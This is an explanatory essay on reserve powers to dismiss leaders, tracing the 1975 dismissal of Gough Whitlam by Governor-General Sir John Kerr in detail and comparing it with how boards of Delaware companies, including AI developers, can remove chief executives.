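# Reserve powers to dismiss a leader: the 1975 Australian dismissal and the removal of AI company chief executives

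## Who can dismiss a prime minister, and who can dismiss a chief executive

A reserve power is a power that a head of state may use without, or against, the government's advice. In November 1975 Australia's Governor-General, Sir John Kerr, used one to dismiss the elected Prime Minister, Gough Whitlam, and constitutional lawyers still argue about whether he should have. In a company, the board of directors may replace the chief executive, usually without having to prove anything. The two kinds of dismissal have become more alike because OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, have each given a body set up for public purposes the power to choose directors, and so a say over who runs the company. OpenAI's board had already found in November 2023 that a dismissal can be hard to carry through, when it removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned within days.

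### Head of state and head of government

In parliamentary democracies, two people share the work that a US president does alone. The head of state represents the country and performs its formal acts, such as signing bills into law. The head of government, usually a prime minister, runs the country. Australia's head of state is King Charles III, and a Governor-General carries out the role there as his representative.

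Read on its own, the Australian Constitution appears to make the Governor-General the ruler. Section 61 lets the Governor-General exercise the executive power, section 68 adds command of the armed forces, and under section 64 ministers hold office "during the pleasure of the Governor-General". The text mentions neither the Prime Minister nor the Cabinet. In the Parliamentary Education Office's *Australia's Constitution*, the government's lawyers explain this omission by the principle of responsible government, under which ministers sit in parliament and answer to it, and the Governor-General acts on their recommendations. These recommendations are called "advice", although the Governor-General must normally follow them.

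Ministers' advice binds the Governor-General by convention, a constitutional rule that officials treat as binding but courts do not enforce. A Governor-General who ignored that advice on a routine appointment would face strong political opposition but probably no court case. In ordinary times the office has influence at most. The Parliament of Australia's *Powers and functions of the Governor-General* summarises this role using the three rights that the nineteenth-century writer Walter Bagehot gave the Crown, which are to be consulted, to encourage and to warn.

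A prime minister's position depends on the lower house, which in Australia is the House of Representatives. The government must keep the confidence of the House, which means that a majority there is willing to let it go on governing. It must also obtain supply, parliament's approval of the money it needs to keep running. Section 83 of the Constitution forbids drawing money from the Treasury without an appropriation made by law, so a government without supply eventually cannot pay its staff. The upper house, the Senate, may not originate or amend the main money bills, but section 53 leaves it free to reject them. A prime minister can therefore hold the confidence of the House and still run short of money, as Whitlam did in 1975.

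Because these two votes decide whether a government survives, a party without a majority can govern if other parties promise to support it on both, or even just to not oppose it. New Zealand's governing parties were in that position at the start of December 2026, with no deal yet with a smaller party called Opportunity. The commentator David Farrar (2026) calculated in *How could there be a second election?* that the government would win a confidence vote by 65 to 58 if Opportunity simply abstained. If the Prime Minister asked for a fresh election instead, the Governor-General could well insist that parliament vote first.

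There is no fixed definition of which votes count as votes of confidence, and in Britain, as the Institute for Government notes, ministers may themselves declare that a vote is one. Governments rarely lose such votes. The Parliament of Australia's *Functions of the House* lists eight defeats since federation in 1901 that led to a resignation or an election, the last of them in 1941. Prime ministers more often leave because they have lost the support of their own side. Keir Starmer announced his resignation as Britain's prime minister on 20 July 2026, two years after a landslide, and Craig (2026), in *Uncomfortable, But Not Unconstitutional*, attributes this to misjudgements that drained his support in parliament and the country.

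### The reserve powers

Davidson (2025), in *Uncertainty and the Exercise of Reserve Powers*, traces the reserve powers to the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, when the British Crown's discretionary powers passed to the state. Politicians agreed on who should control most of these powers and left the few they could not agree about with the monarch. Following the constitutional scholar Anne Twomey, Davidson treats three reserve powers as classic: appointing a prime minister, dismissing one, and refusing to dissolve parliament for an election. Davidson places forcing a dissolution against the prime minister's wishes in a disputed group, along with refusing assent to a bill. Official lists vary. The Australian government's lawyers count "probably only four" reserve powers, while the Governor-General of New Zealand includes forcing a dissolution without marking it as doubtful.

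Appointing a leader usually involves no choice, because one candidate clearly has majority support. It requires a real decision in a hung parliament, where no party has a majority. Tasmania, an Australian state with its own governor, elected one in July 2025, with 14 Liberals, 10 Labor members and 11 others. The Governor, Barbara Baker, explained her decision in *Reasons for the Appointment of the Premier to Form a Government* (2025). State law ends ministers' terms about a week after the official return of the election results, so she could not wait for a vote in parliament. She applied the convention that the incumbent may stay and face the house, reappointed the Liberal premier, Jeremy Rockliff, and left the house to decide whether he would stay in office when it met on 19 August.

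Refusing to dissolve parliament can end a government, as dismissal does. Three Australian prime ministers, Chris Watson in 1904, George Reid in 1905 and Andrew Fisher in 1909, lost a vote in the House, asked for an election, were refused and resigned. Each time, the Governor-General commissioned a rival. Twomey, in *Harry Evans and 1975*, finds refusal most likely in the first six to nine months after an election, when voters' last decision deserves a chance to work. This is only a tendency, since Fisher's parliament was over two years old. Refusal also requires an alternative government. When Tasmanian Premier Rockliff lost a confidence vote in June 2025, Governor Baker granted him an election, as AAP's *State on edge over potential snap election call* reported, because no one else could form a government. She did so despite the short time since the last election and a public mood against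 another.

A government that has lost the confidence of the lower house must resign or advise an election, and hardly anyone disputes that the head of state may dismiss it if it does neither. Twomey makes an exception for a government that lost confidence only because members were absent or ill. It should have a reasonable time to win confidence back, and some Australian states with fixed parliamentary terms allow eight days for this. Other grounds are less settled. The Parliamentary Education Office's *What are reserve powers?* includes law-breaking by a prime minister or minister, and opinion split in 1975 over failure to obtain supply. In a lecture at Australia's High Court, Twomey identified responsibility to parliament as the main principle behind the grounds for dismissal, alongside the rule of law and necessity.

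### Why the powers survive

Australia's founders deliberately left the reserve powers unwritten. Edmund Barton, who led the drafting in 1897, wanted them treated as they were in England. He feared ridicule in London if the text included conventions as well as law, and he valued the flexibility. Flexibility is still the main argument for leaving the powers unwritten, because nobody can list every crisis in advance and written grounds make it easier for judges to second-guess a dismissal. In 1936 Herbert Evatt, an Australian judge and later a politician, argued for writing the powers down because a cautious Governor-General may fail to act when the limits are unclear, and an over-zealous one may act without good reason.

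Attempts to follow Evatt have stalled. A constitutional convention in Brisbane in 1985 wrote a non-binding list of 18 practices. The Australian Republican Movement, which wants an Australian head of state, has proposed going further. AUSPUBLAW's *The Devil is in the Detail* (2022) interprets the plan as extinguishing every reserve power not in the constitutional text and expressly letting the head of state end a prime minister's appointment without ministerial advice.

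The powers may have an effect even when they are rarely used, because a prime minister who knows that dismissal is possible may behave better. Davidson accepts this argument but admits that nobody knows how large the effect is, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure it. Rare use also means that there are few precedents to guide each decision. To address this, Davidson proposes a code of practice that parliament would expect the Governor-General to follow. He draws on the Canadian political scientist Bruce Hicks, who studied the 2008 dispute in which Canada's Governor-General let a prime minister suspend parliament two sitting days before a likely defeat. Hicks concluded that uncertainty about what she would do added to the sense of crisis. A code would reduce that uncertainty, but only for the kinds of dispute its drafters had thought of.

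### From shareholders to chief executive

Shareholders own a company and elect its board of directors, but they do not ordinarily run it. Section 141 of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, under which OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, puts the business under the board's direction. The board chooses the officers, the most senior of whom is the chief executive, and may dismiss them.

Shareholders who dislike a chief executive normally have to work through the board, however many shares they own. John Gorman, a majority shareholder, relied on a bylaw that let shareholders remove officers directly, but the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes, struck it down in 2015. As the law firm Hodgson Russ explains in *Gorman v. Salamone*, the court thought the bylaw would interfere too much with one of the directors' most important functions. A company can give shareholders that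 power only in its certificate of incorporation, the founding document that ranks above the bylaws.

Chief executives often sit on the board too. Directors can dismiss a chief executive from that job but not from the board, because, as Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* explains, only shareholders can remove a director. A dismissed chief executive may therefore still have a vote at the next board meeting.

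Removal without cause requires no reason, while removal for cause requires proof of misconduct or incapacity. Under Australia's Constitution, ministers serve at pleasure, but section 72 allows federal judges to be removed only for "proved misbehaviour or incapacity", at the request of both houses. In Delaware, shareholders can normally remove a director without cause, so they need not prove anything, according to the law firm Thompson Hine's *Avoiding Tripwires*. The chief exception is a staggered board, whose members serve overlapping terms of up to three years and can be removed by shareholders only for cause unless the certificate provides otherwise. If shareholders elect three of nine directors each year, a hostile majority needs two annual meetings to take control, and these may be as much as thirteen months apart, according to *Delaware Court Invalidates Commonly Used Corporate Classified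 Board Provision* (2016).

Shares need not carry equal votes. If a company has 100 shares, and its founder owns ten that carry ten votes each while the other 90 carry one vote each, the founder has 100 of the 190 votes, about 53 per cent, with a tenth of the shares. A certificate of incorporation may also let one class of shares elect certain directors, however few shares that class contains. These voting rights determine who controls the board, and so who can dismiss the chief executive.

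OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, a type of US company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. This status does not change who can dismiss a chief executive, but it gives directors a lawful reason to remove one who is making shareholders richer at the expense of that purpose.

An ordinary company's board looks more like a lower house of parliament than a Governor-General. Shareholders elect the board, and the chief executive needs its continuing support. If that arrangement fails, nobody outside it may step in. A body that chooses directors without answering to shareholders is closer to a Governor-General, which is why the 1975 dismissal is relevant to AI companies.

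### Six questions for every case

The same six questions apply to any dismissal power. The answers below cover the Governor-General dismissing an Australian prime minister and the board of an ordinary Delaware company dismissing its chief executive.

| Question | Prime minister | Chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the power? | The Governor-General alone | The board, normally by majority vote |
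| On what ground? | Convention supplies the grounds, and only loss of confidence is settled | None needed, though a contract may make dismissal without cause expensive |
| With what warning? | The Constitution requires none | The statute requires none |
| Who succeeds? | A person whom the Governor-General appoints, sometimes as a caretaker until an election | Whoever the bylaws provide for, or else the board's choice |
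| Who reviews the decision? | The House and the voters | Shareholders when they next vote on directors, and courts on whether the removal was valid |
| Can the dismissed person remove the holder first? | Yes, by advising the monarch to recall the Governor-General | Only with enough votes to replace the directors |

Courts play a larger part in some countries than the table shows. In April 2026 the chief justice of Solomon Islands ordered the Prime Minister, Jeremiah Manele, to convene parliament within three business days and face a motion of no confidence. Mathieson (2026), in *Solomon Islands Governor-General refuses to recall parliament amid court of appeal hearing*, reported that the government appealed and that the Governor-General declined to recall parliament while the appeal was pending. The appeal delayed the vote. Australians would leave a prime minister's duty to face such a motion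 to convention rather than to a court.

A Governor-General who warns a prime minister of dismissal risks being removed first. The prime minister chooses the Governor-General and can advise the monarch to end the appointment, so the Governor-General lacks the security of tenure that section 72 gives to judges. In Twomey's view, the Governor-General would win any such "race to the palace", because a dismissal takes effect at once, while the monarch's officials can delay until the request comes from someone no longer in office. By the same reasoning, a Governor-General who fears removal has reason to dismiss the prime minister without notice, which is hard to reconcile with Bagehot's right to warn.

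A chief executive with a majority of the votes can avoid dismissal by replacing the directors before they act. Delaware law limits this power. If one class of shares elects a director, only that class can remove the director without cause, and other shareholders, including a controlling founder, must show cause.

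## Australia, 1975: how the Governor-General dismissed the Prime Minister

On 11 November 1975 Sir John Kerr dismissed Gough Whitlam, whose Labor Party still had a majority in the House of Representatives. Within four hours Kerr had appointed the Leader of the Opposition, Malcolm Fraser, as prime minister, signed the budget bills into law and dissolved both houses of parliament for an election. No Governor-General had dismissed an Australian prime minister before, and none has since. The immediate cause was a dispute over supply that began 26 days earlier, when the Senate put off voting on the budget. The dispute grew out of three years in which Whitlam controlled the House but not the Senate.

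### A majority in one house

Labor won the House in December 1972, after 23 years in opposition, but held only 26 of the 60 seats in the Senate. The Liberal and Country parties, which worked together as the Coalition, held another 26 and could usually count on five senators from a smaller party. According to the Parliament of Australia's *The crisis of 1974-75*, the Senate rejected 68 government bills in its first 71 years and 93 in the next three, though it also passed 508 bills in those three years.

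Section 57 of the Constitution sets out how to settle disagreements between the houses. If the Senate rejects a bill passed by the House, fails to pass it, or amends it in a way the House will not accept, the House may pass the bill again after three months. If the Senate blocks it again in any of these ways, the Governor-General may dissolve both houses at once, which is called a double dissolution. Senators otherwise serve fixed six-year terms, with half facing election every three years, and a double dissolution is the only way to put them all up for election early. If the new houses still disagree about the bill, they may vote on it together in a joint sitting.

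Whitlam used this procedure in April 1974. The Coalition had moved to hold up a money bill until he agreed to an election for the House, and he replied by advising a double dissolution. He relied on six other bills that the Senate had already refused twice, because it had not yet refused the money bill. A double dissolution therefore needs a qualifying bill, but not necessarily the one that caused the dispute. The then Governor-General, Sir Paul Hasluck, agreed on condition that parliament first provided money for the public service, as one of his predecessors had done in 1914. The Senate then passed the money bills.

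The election on 18 May 1974 returned Labor with a majority of five in the House. In the Senate, Labor and the Coalition won 29 seats each, and two senators belonged to neither side. A joint sitting in August passed the six bills, but the government still had no Senate majority for any new bill. Whitlam had chosen Kerr, the chief justice of New South Wales, to succeed Hasluck, whose term was ending, and Kerr had taken office in July.

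Two vacancies then shifted the balance in the Senate against Whitlam. When a senator died or resigned, the state's parliament chose the replacement, and since 1949 every state had picked someone from the departing senator's party. In February 1975 Whitlam appointed one of his own senators, Lionel Murphy, to the High Court. The New South Wales parliament, which had a Liberal majority, replaced Murphy with an independent. A Labor senator from Queensland, Bertie Milliner, died in June, and the Queensland parliament rejected Labor's candidate and chose Albert Field, who had made clear he would not support Whitlam.

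Labor challenged Field's eligibility in the High Court, and he stayed on leave while the case was open. Custom allowed the Coalition to keep one of its senators out of the chamber to balance his absence, but it refused, and so had 30 votes to 29. Had Milliner lived, the Senate could have split 30 to 30. A tied vote in the Senate defeats a motion, so the Coalition could not have passed a resolution delaying the budget, although a tie would still have let it vote the budget down.

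Labor's majority in the House also shrank, to three, when it lost the Tasmanian seat of Bass in a by-election in June 1975 on a swing of more than 17 per cent. The result suggested that the Coalition would win an early general election, which gave Fraser, its leader since March, a reason to force one.

### The loans affair

Fraser had said on becoming leader that a government with a majority in the House could expect to serve its full three years unless something extraordinary happened. The loans affair provided such an event. In December 1974 Whitlam and three ministers authorised the minister for minerals and energy, Rex Connor, to borrow up to 4 billion US dollars overseas for development projects. Connor dealt with a little-known financier, Tirath Khemlani, who claimed to have access to the new oil wealth of the Middle East. Federal borrowing normally needed approval from the Loan Council,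 on which the states also sat. The government avoided this by describing the loan as being for temporary purposes.

The government never obtained a loan, and the political damage came from what ministers told parliament. Whitlam dismissed his deputy, Jim Cairns, in July 1975 for misleading the House. The government had withdrawn Connor's authority on 20 May, but on 13 October a Melbourne newspaper published documents supporting Khemlani's allegation that Connor had stayed in regular contact with him. Connor resigned the next day. On 15 October Fraser announced that the Senate would delay the money bills until Whitlam called an election.

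### The Senate defers the budget

On 16 October the Senate resolved not to proceed with the two main appropriation bills until the government agreed to "submit itself to the judgment of the people". The Coalition deferred the bills rather than rejecting them. Fraser explained to Kerr that deferred bills would stay in the Senate's hands, ready to pass at any time. Fraser could therefore end the shortage of money within minutes if he got an election.

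On the same day the House declared its confidence in the government and claimed sole control of supply. It passed the appropriation bills again on 22 and 29 October, and the Senate deferred them each time. These repeated votes could not trigger section 57. The three months would have run from the Senate's first refusal, so the House could not have passed a qualifying bill until mid-January 1976, well after the money would have run out.

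Estimates of when the money would run out varied. Parliament had passed separate supply bills to cover July to November, the first five months of the financial year, and the Parliament of Australia's *Double dissolutions* puts the expected shortfall before 30 November. The Treasurer, Bill Hayden, told Kerr on 6 November that the money would last until 27 November. In his *Letter from Sir John Kerr* (1975), written that day to the Queen's private secretary, Sir Martin Charteris, Kerr reported that most public servants would probably be paid up to the last payday in November but not on 11 December. When Kerr acted on 11 November, the government had about 16 days of money left by Hayden's estimate, and the first payday it was expected to miss was a month away.

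The government had a plan to carry on without money from parliament. It would give public servants, soldiers and contractors certificates stating what it owed them, which they would use as security for bank loans. The government would pay the interest later, which would require a new law. Kerr thought the scheme unsatisfactory because it would leave out parts of the budget, including Medibank, the national health scheme. He also expected someone to challenge it in the High Court.

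Kerr and Fraser each proposed a compromise. On 30 October Kerr suggested that the Senate might pass the budget if Whitlam delayed the next Senate election until the middle of 1976. Whitlam refused. On 3 November Fraser dropped his demand for an immediate election and offered to let the budget pass if the House election was held with the next half-Senate election, which could have been as late as May or June 1976. Whitlam told Kerr that he rejected this too, and that Kerr could get a House election only by dismissing him. Kerr quoted this remark in the letter of dismissal.

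Whitlam preferred an election for only half the Senate, which the law required before 30 June 1976 anyway. Most of the winners would not take their seats until 1 July, but the four new senators for the two mainland territories and the successors to the two replacement senators would take theirs at once. If Labor had won nearly all of these six seats, it could have had a majority of 33 to 31 for a few months and used it to pass the budget.

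The plan needed help from Labor's opponents and a good deal of luck. State governors issue the formal orders for Senate elections on the advice of their premiers. On 2 November, the Coalition's leaders threatened that its four state premiers would block these orders. The election would also have been held while the government's money was running out, because Whitlam did not intend to ask the Senate for temporary funds.

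### Each man could remove the other

Whitlam could ask the Queen to recall Kerr while he was still Prime Minister, but Kerr could dismiss him at any time. Both men knew this and joked about it. The Canberra Times' *Letters describe country on collision course of historic proportions* recounts that Kerr told Charteris that Whitlam had spoken several times of a "race to the palace". At an official function in October, Whitlam said the outcome might depend on whether he reached the Queen to have Kerr recalled before Kerr dismissed him. Whitlam later called the comment flippant, but Kerr thought there was something serious behind it.

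Kerr had grounds for his view. In 1916 the premier of New South Wales had replaced a state governor who objected to his plans. On 15 October 1975 the governor of Queensland, Sir Colin Hannah, criticised Whitlam's government in a speech. Hannah held a standing commission to act as Governor-General if Kerr died, resigned or left the country. Whitlam at once asked the Palace to cancel the commission, and it did. Charteris (1975), in *Letter from the Palace*, had already told Kerr on 2 October that the Queen would greatly dislike a request for his recall but would in the end have to follow her Prime Minister's advice.

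Cancelling Hannah's commission took ten days, which supports Twomey's view that Kerr would have had time to dismiss Whitlam before any recall took effect. But Kerr was worried about more than being recalled first. He later explained that a request for his recall would have drawn the Queen into Australian politics, and he thought a warning would not change Whitlam's mind. He therefore stayed on friendly terms with Whitlam and did not tell him what he was considering.

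Kerr's secrecy protected his position, but it also meant that the prospect of dismissal could not change Whitlam's course. Tony Mulvihill, a Labor senator, recalled Whitlam returning from meetings with Kerr and assuring colleagues that the Governor-General would have to do what Whitlam wanted. Whitlam had said that there would be a House election only if he was dismissed, but he made no preparations for dismissal.

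### The morning of 11 November

By his own account, Kerr concluded on 6 November that neither side would give way. He then consulted the Chief Justice, Sir Garfield Barwick, who advised in writing that Kerr had the power to dismiss Whitlam. Tuesday 11 November was the last day to call an election that could be held before Christmas.

At 9 am Whitlam and two of his ministers met Fraser and the Country Party's leader, Doug Anthony, at Parliament House. They failed to agree, and Whitlam told the Coalition leaders that he would advise Kerr to hold a half-Senate election on 13 December. Fraser warned him that Kerr might make up his own mind, but Whitlam rejected the idea. Whitlam then telephoned Kerr for an appointment, and they settled on lunchtime because Kerr was about to attend the Remembrance Day ceremony.

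Fraser later said that Kerr also telephoned him that morning and asked whether he would secure supply, advise an election for both houses and introduce no new policies if he became prime minister. Kerr denied that this call took place. Both men agreed that Kerr asked Fraser these questions in person later that day.

When the House met at 11.45 am, Fraser moved a motion of censure against the government. Historic Hansard's *House of Representatives* (1975) records the debate, held an hour before the dismissal. Fraser attacked Whitlam for planning to govern without parliament's approval of the money. He objected that a half-Senate election could give control of the Senate to a party that had lost, and would leave the government without supply in the meantime. Whitlam replied that only the House could decide who governed, and that Fraser had avoided it throughout the crisis. He moved an amendment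 to censure Fraser instead.

### The meeting at Government House

Kerr had asked Fraser to come to Government House after Whitlam, but Whitlam left late and Fraser arrived first. Staff showed Fraser into a side room and moved his car. Whitlam came in just before 1 pm carrying the letter that advised the half-Senate election. According to Kerr, before Whitlam could present it, Kerr asked whether he intended to govern without supply, and Whitlam said he did. Kerr told Whitlam he was withdrawing his commission and gave him a letter and a four-page statement of reasons.

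The two men later disagreed about what happened next. Kerr wrote that Whitlam stood up, looked at the telephones and said he must contact the Palace at once, and that Kerr replied it was too late because Whitlam was no longer prime minister. Whitlam denied saying this. He said he asked whether Kerr had consulted the Palace, and Kerr answered that he did not need to. A handwritten note on the copy of the dismissal letter published by the National Archives of Australia records the time as 1 pm, followed by 1.20 pm and "Lodge", the prime minister's residence, where Whitlam went next.

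Kerr based the dismissal on section 64 of the Constitution, under which ministers hold office at the Governor-General's pleasure and the House has no part in the decision. He added that all the other ministers' appointments ended with Whitlam's, because they held office on the same terms. Kerr's letter mentions only section 64, but *The crisis of 1974-75* treats section 62 as the source of the power to dismiss. That section uses similar words about the Executive Council, the body of ministers that formally advises the Governor-General.

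In the letter, Kerr wrote that he was dismissing Whitlam for refusing to resign or advise an election for the House. He wrote that he had decided to act if Whitlam kept to this position that day, and then that "You have persisted in your attitude". Kerr must have prepared the letter before the meeting, and so before Whitlam had given the answer it described. By his own account, Kerr would not have dismissed a prime minister who agreed to an election, so Whitlam had a way out, at least in principle. But Kerr did not tell him that his job depended on his answer.

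### Fraser's conditions

Kerr then sent for Fraser and swore him in at about 1.30 pm. Section 64 lets a Governor-General appoint a minister who belongs to parliament, or joins it within three months, and does not require that minister to have a majority. Convention does require a prime minister to have the confidence of the House, which Fraser was known to lack. Kerr therefore appointed him for a limited purpose and a short time.

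In *Fraser's Acceptance Of A Caretaker Commission* (1975), the letter he signed that day, Fraser promised to try immediately to get the appropriation bills through the Senate and, once supply was secure, to recommend dissolving both houses. He also promised that until the election his government would be a caretaker, making no appointments or dismissals and starting no new policies. In *The Caretaker Ministry* (1975), a statement issued soon afterwards, he added that he would not hold inquiries into the Whitlam government during the campaign or change its policies before the result was known.

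The order of the undertakings mattered, because nobody can pass a budget once parliament is dissolved. Kerr needed the budget passed before he dissolved parliament, a condition his predecessors had also attached to the double dissolutions of 1914 and 1974. Only Fraser could get it passed at once, because his own senators were blocking it. Appointing him made the change of government quick, but it also gave the office of prime minister to the leader of the party that had created the shortage of funds.

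As far as anyone knew, no court could have enforced anything in the letter. If Fraser had broken his word before the election, Kerr's remedy would have been to dismiss him as well. Fraser also had his own reason to keep his word, because he wanted the election he had promised to call.

### The afternoon in parliament

Whitlam had lunch at the Lodge, told the aides who joined him what had happened and drafted a motion for the House. He did not tell Labor's leaders in the Senate, who had already planned to bring the appropriation bills forward again that afternoon. Labor's Senate leader, Ken Wriedt, moved the bills believing his party was still in government. The Coalition's Senate leader had by then heard from Fraser and let them through. Wriedt received reliable word of the dismissal at about 2.15 pm, too late to withdraw the motion, and the bills passed at 2.24 pm.

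Labor senators did not know that Whitlam had been dismissed when they helped Fraser keep his first promise, to pass supply, within an hour of his taking office. If they had known, they could have used procedure to delay the bills. They could not have blocked them permanently, because the Coalition had 30 votes to their side's 29, but even a few hours' delay might have changed what happened that afternoon, since Fraser could not recommend a dissolution until supply had passed.

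The House of Representatives first finished the morning's debate. Its *Votes and Proceedings* (1975) records that members carried Whitlam's amended motion censuring Fraser, as Leader of the Opposition, by 63 votes to 56. Fraser had by then been prime minister for about an hour. At 2.34 pm he announced his appointment and its terms. He then moved that the House adjourn and lost by 55 votes to 64.

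Whitlam then moved a motion of no confidence in the new Prime Minister, Malcolm Fraser, which also asked the Speaker, Gordon Scholes, to advise Kerr to call on Whitlam to form a government. Whitlam argued that he could govern because the Senate had passed the budget, ending the deadlock, and his party had a majority in the House. The House passed the motion by 64 votes to 54. Both houses had now undercut Kerr's stated reason for changing the government, but Fraser was still the only person who could advise him.

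Scholes suspended the sitting at 3.15 pm to take the resolution to Government House. Kerr's office first told him that an appointment might not be possible that day, then gave him one for 4.45 pm after he threatened to recall the House and report the refusal. The appropriation bills went to Government House ahead of him, and Kerr signed them. Whitlam later thought that Scholes should have kept the bills and brought them to Kerr himself, which would have forced Kerr to hear the House's view before supply was secured.

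The *Vice-Regal notice* (1975), the official list of Kerr's engagements that a newspaper printed the next morning, shows that Kerr received Fraser that afternoon together with Clarence Harders, the head of the Attorney-General's Department, and saw Scholes later. At 4.30 pm, on Fraser's advice, Kerr dissolved both houses. At 4.45 pm, while Scholes was at Government House, Kerr's official secretary, David Smith, read the proclamation from the steps of Parliament House to a crowd booing so loudly that few could hear him. The House never resumed its sitting.

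### The bills that made the dissolution lawful

The budget bills could not justify the dissolution under section 57, because the Senate had deferred them for less than four weeks and then passed them. Kerr instead used older bills, each of which the House had passed twice and the Senate had refused twice. *Kerr's Proclamation Dissolving Parliament* lists 21 of them, including bills to redraw electoral boundaries in five states, pay for health insurance and end appeals to the Privy Council, a court in London. Whitlam's government had let these bills accumulate, and he could have used them to seek a double dissolution himself at any point in the crisis.

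All 21 were Labor bills that the Coalition had opposed, and the Prime Minister who now relied on them did not want them to pass. Kerr could not have used section 57 without this arrangement, because convention requires a prime minister's advice for a double dissolution and Whitlam would not give it. *The crisis of 1974-75* quotes the writer David Solomon, who pointed out that Kerr had to dismiss one prime minister and appoint another to find an adviser who would recommend what he wanted to do.

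The Governor-General therefore needed two powers. Section 64 allowed him to remove the Prime Minister, but Labor would still have controlled the House and could have defeated Fraser's government in any vote there. Section 57 allowed him to dissolve both houses. Without bills that met the conditions of section 57, Fraser could have advised an ordinary election for the House, but not all of the senators who blocked the budget would have had to face the voters.

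### Kerr's stated reasons

Kerr published his reasons on the day of the dismissal, in a statement that the National Archives of Australia has reproduced in full. He argued that because the Senate can reject money bills under section 53 of the Constitution, an Australian government needs both houses to agree to supply, while a British one needs only the House of Commons. In his view, a prime minister who cannot get supply must resign or advise a general election. If he will do neither, Kerr wrote, the Governor-General has "the authority and indeed the duty" to withdraw his commission.

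This argument treats the loss of supply as a ground for dismissal even when the government keeps the confidence of the lower house. Kerr considered the objection that convention forbids the Senate from blocking a budget and answered that the Constitution must prevail over any convention. But his next step, that a government without supply must resign or call an election, was a principle of responsible government that does not appear in the Constitution's text. The argument therefore places the text above convention to establish the Senate's power to block supply, but relies on convention to determine what must happen when the Senate uses that power.

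Kerr also explained why he had rejected the alternatives. Waiting for section 57 to apply to the budget would take too long, and the plan to pay people through the banks was not, he wrote, "a satisfactory alternative to supply". A half-Senate election without supply offered no prompt or clear prospect of ending the deadlock, and he would have felt obliged to refuse it. He avoided formally refusing a serving prime minister's advice by dismissing Whitlam before accepting the letter advising that election.

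Kerr said he dismissed Whitlam to let the voters decide. He did not claim that Whitlam had broken the law or cite the loans affair, which was the Coalition's main justification for blocking the budget. His ground was narrow and easy to check, since anyone could see whether the Senate had passed the bills. It was harder to judge whether the politicians still had time to settle the dispute, and Kerr concluded that there was "no likelihood of a compromise".

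### The Speaker's appeal and the election

Scholes wrote to the Queen on 12 November. In the letter, which the National Archives of Australia holds, he pointed out that the Senate had approved supply before 2.25 pm and that the House had voted against Fraser at 3.15 pm. He argued that the House had therefore expressed its view when there was no longer a shortage of money, and was entitled to have that view considered. He called Kerr's decision not to see him until after the dissolution an act of contempt for the House, and asked the Queen to restore Whitlam to office.

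On 17 November, the Queen's private secretary replied that the Constitution placed these powers firmly in the Governor-General's hands and that only he could commission an Australian prime minister (*Letter From The Queen's Private Secretary*, 1975). He added that the Queen was following events closely, but that it "would not be proper for her to intervene in person".

The reply left Whitlam's supporters with no one above Kerr to appeal to, because in the Palace's view the Queen could not undo the Governor-General's decision. Once Kerr had sworn in Fraser as Prime Minister, only Fraser could advise her to recall Kerr. Parliament had been dissolved, so the only review left was the election on 13 December, 32 days after the dismissal.

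Whitlam made the dismissal the centre of his campaign and drew large crowds, including 30,000 people at the official launch in Sydney. The Coalition campaigned on the economy. By the end of the first week, opinion polls showed a nine-point swing against Labor.

The Coalition won 91 seats in the House to Labor's 36. Its majority of 55 was the largest in Australian history at the time. In the Senate, which had grown to 64 seats with the addition of senators for the territories, it won 35 seats to Labor's 27. Fraser's government had the votes to pass the 21 bills that had been the grounds for the dissolution, but it did not reintroduce any of them.

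## Whether the 1975 dismissal was lawful and justified

The December 1975 election decided who would govern Australia, but Australians still argue about the dismissal, often about different questions. Kerr may have had the legal power to dismiss a prime minister even if convention barred him from using it in a dispute over supply. Even if convention allowed it, he may have acted too early or treated Whitlam unfairly. His legal power is the easiest of these points to establish.

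### The legal power

Section 64 of the Constitution, on which Kerr relied, sets no conditions for ending a minister's appointment. Whitlam and the Labor Party nevertheless condemned the dismissal as illegal, and the government's own lawyers had given them some support. In October Bob Ellicott, a Liberal politician and former solicitor-general, had argued that a Governor-General must act as soon as the Senate refuses supply. Kerr asked the government's lawyers whether Ellicott was right, and *Letter from Sir John Kerr dated 20th November 1975* (Kerr, 1975) describes the draft answer he received on 6 November. The Solicitor-General, Maurice Byers, accepted that the reserve powers existed but gravely doubted that they could still be used to force an election, because governors-general had used them so rarely. Kerr took a position between the two, deciding that he did not have to act at once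 but could act later.

Long disuse can weaken a convention, but it does not repeal a section of the Constitution. Byers's doubt is therefore more about whether Kerr should have used the power than whether he had it. According to Kerr, Byers advised on the afternoon of 11 November that Kerr could still use the reserve powers, even though the House had just voted to bring Whitlam back. No court has ruled on the dismissal. Gareth Evans, a constitutional lawyer who became Labor's Attorney-General in 1983, remains one of Kerr's fiercest critics, but his disgust in *Never say never to a new constitutional crisis* (Evans, 2025) is at the breach of conventions.

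### The argument from supply

The Chief Justice, Sir Garfield Barwick, gave Kerr the case for dismissal in a short letter. Barwick (1975), in *Sir Garfield Barwick’s Advice To Sir John Kerr*, reasoned in these steps, which Kerr's published statement also follows:

1. The Senate may refuse supply, even to a government with a majority in the House.
2. A prime minister who cannot obtain supply must resign or advise a general election.
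3. If the prime minister will do neither, the Governor-General may dismiss him.
4. The Governor-General should then appoint the Leader of the Opposition as a caretaker, if he can secure supply, until an election.

Few people now deny that section 53 leaves the Senate free to reject a budget. Charteris had told Kerr so on 2 October, two weeks before the crisis began. Whitlam's supporters argued that convention forbade the Senate to use the power. Rodan (2025), in *1975*, finds little evidence of an agreed convention. Governments had usually controlled the Senate, so the question seldom came up. When an opposition with a Senate majority threatened supply in 1931, the two sides settled on a concession. In 1972 the Senate's chief official, James Odgers, wrote that the power could be "brought out and used when circumstances warrant".

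Whitlam had himself urged the Senate in 1970 to reject a tax bill to destroy the Liberal government, and in 1971 he said Labor would consider opposing supply to force an election. The Liberal MP Julian Leeser (2025), in *50th Anniversary of the Dismissal*, counted 170 occasions between 1950 and 1970 when Labor tried the tactic in the Senate. All of them failed, so they are poor precedents for actually stopping a budget, but they do suggest that Labor saw no convention against trying.

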